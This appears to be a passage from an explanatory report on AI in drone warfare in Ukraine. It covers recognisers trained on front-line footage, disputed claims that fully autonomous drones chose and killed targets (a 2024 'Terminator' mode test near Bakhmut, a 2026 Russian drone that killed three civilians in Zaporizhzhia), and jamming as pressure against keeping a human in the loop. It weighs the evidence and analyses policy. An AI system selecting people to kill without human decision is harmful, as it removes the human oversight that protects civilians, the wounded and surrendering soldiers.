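UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* reports that developers also use battlefield footage to teach AI systems to recognise Russian vehicles, artillery positions and troop movements, and that Ukraine has offered the data to Britain and other allies. CSIS explains that such systems need constant updates because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

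This kind of retraining uses collected footage, so it produces a series of frozen recognisers, like the weekly updates to the hypothetical drone under the American directive. There is no good public evidence that drones in Ukraine retrain themselves in flight.

Footage from the front is more realistic than simulated footage, but it too is biased, because strike recordings mostly show things that pilots decided to attack. Ambulances, farm lorries and surrendering soldiers will be scarce unless someone deliberately adds pictures of them. A recogniser trained on this footage could therefore get better at finding tanks without learning much about what to spare. Public reports give hit rates but apparently not false alarm rates, which would reveal this problem.

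### Has a machine chosen whom to kill?

The most explicit claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), he describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode. In this mode, they were to find and attack any target within a set area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones sent back no video.

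People later flew other drones over the area and found that a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck had been hit. Kokhanovskyy inferred that the quadcopters had hit them. That is plausible, but nobody watched the attack, and many other weapons on that active front could have killed two soldiers. The claim comes from a manufacturer and has no published recording to support it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions (InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, 2026).

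In a second case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others, and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target (Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026, citing The New York Times). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that drone experts contributed to the account. The drone contained an Nvidia minicomputer, which Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia but buyers can get on resale markets (Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

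Wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's story, but the computer alone proves little. The same chip could run software that only follows a target marked by a pilot. To show that the drone chose the target itself, investigators would need its software and ideally its log. Ukraine also has an interest in blaming a Russian machine. If the investigators are right, it is unclear whether the drone recognised the petrol station as a target its makers had intended or mistook it for something else. In either case, attacking a civilian petrol station would be unlawful unless the station was in military use.

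There are credible reports that both sides have used machines to select targets, but neither case has been publicly proven. Some Ukrainian software already makes other decisions. Euromaidan Press reports more than 100 missions with Swarmer, a program that lets a group of drones decide among themselves which one strikes first.

### Which limits survived

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. The rule might therefore be little more than current practice, which commanders could change without a public decision.

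| Weapon | Who picks the individual target? | Limit on target class | Limit on area and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with lock-on | The pilot | Whatever the pilot marks | The last kilometre or so, usually under a minute |
| Interceptor with one click | The operator | Enemy aircraft and drones | Not public |
| Hornet | Not public | Not public | At most its range of just over 200 km and its flight time |
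| Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters | The software, he says | None | A set area, until the batteries run out |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | The software, Ukraine says | Not public | Not public |

Humans have most often kept control of target selection where the pilot can see the target shortly before the link fails. Limiting attacks to a set area also seems practical, since even the "Terminator" test did this. But that test also shows that an area limit achieves little alone. If the software attacks anything it detects, everyone's safety there depends on planners checking beforehand that the area contains no civilians, wounded people or people who want to surrender.

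Batteries and fuel limit how long a drone can fly, and no commander can remove that limit. The limit is short for a quadcopter, but a winged drone that flies 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for two hours. In that time, a truck can change hands and a column of refugees can reach the road.

### Why the human link is under pressure

If one side requires a person to confirm every attack until the end, the other side can defeat its drones with a jammer. Suppose an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 70. A drone that loses its link before a person has made the required decision breaks off, and 80% of the others hit what they attack. The result depends on where the jamming begins. If it begins near the target, it might cut ten links before the pilots have marked a target and 60 afterwards. If it begins far away, it cuts all 70 before they have marked any.

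| Rule | Hits if jamming begins near the target | Hits if it begins far away |
|---|---|---|
| A person must be able to confirm until impact | 24 | 24 |
| A person marks the target, and the drone finishes alone | 72 | 24 |
| The software selects the target | 80 | 80 |

When the jammer is near the target, lock-on triples the number of hits, which is consistent with the figure from CSIS. Letting the software choose the target adds only eight more, so an army could keep human designation and lose few hits. But the enemy can move its jammers forward or make them stronger, and lock-on is then no better than remote control. Each side's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to use machines that select targets. The table also makes the last rule look better than it is, because a hit on a farm lorry counts the same as a hit on a tank.

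Armies can also keep a person involved by having a drone trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This is strong evidence that a frontline force can fight under heavy jamming without letting software choose targets. But cables add weight, can snag and limit range, so they don't work everywhere. A Hornet can't trail 200 kilometres of fibre. The pressure to let software choose is therefore greatest on long flights, when the most time has passed since any decision a person made before launch.

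### Self-guidance can spare bystanders

A drone that loses contact with its pilot may fly on and crash with its explosives into whatever is in front of it, so one that continues to the marked target by itself may well be safer. Self-guiding drones also replace other weapons, such as unguided shells that can land many metres from where the gunners aimed.

Self-guidance can greatly reduce misses. If one drone in five hits its target, an army needs five drones per hit on average, and the other four come down somewhere else. If self-guidance raises the hit rate to 70%, which is within the range that CSIS gives, the army needs about 1.4 drones per hit, and misses per hit fall from 4 to about 0.4. Fewer misses could save many lives when the drones are used in a town.

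A pilot should be able to call off an attack when a child appears, as critics can argue, but a pilot whose link has been jammed can't do so with an ordinary drone either. The best alternative for civilians would be a drone that flies away or crashes in an empty place when it loses its link. Designers could build that into drones used over towns, where the danger to bystanders is greatest, but some attacks would then fail. A commander whose soldiers are under fire from the target will find this hard to accept.

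Accuracy is a much stronger argument for lock-on than for letting software select targets. Better steering means fewer drones miss the chosen target, but it does not improve the choice. A drone that hits 70% of the vehicles it attacks will also hit about 70% of the ambulances it mistakes for troop carriers.
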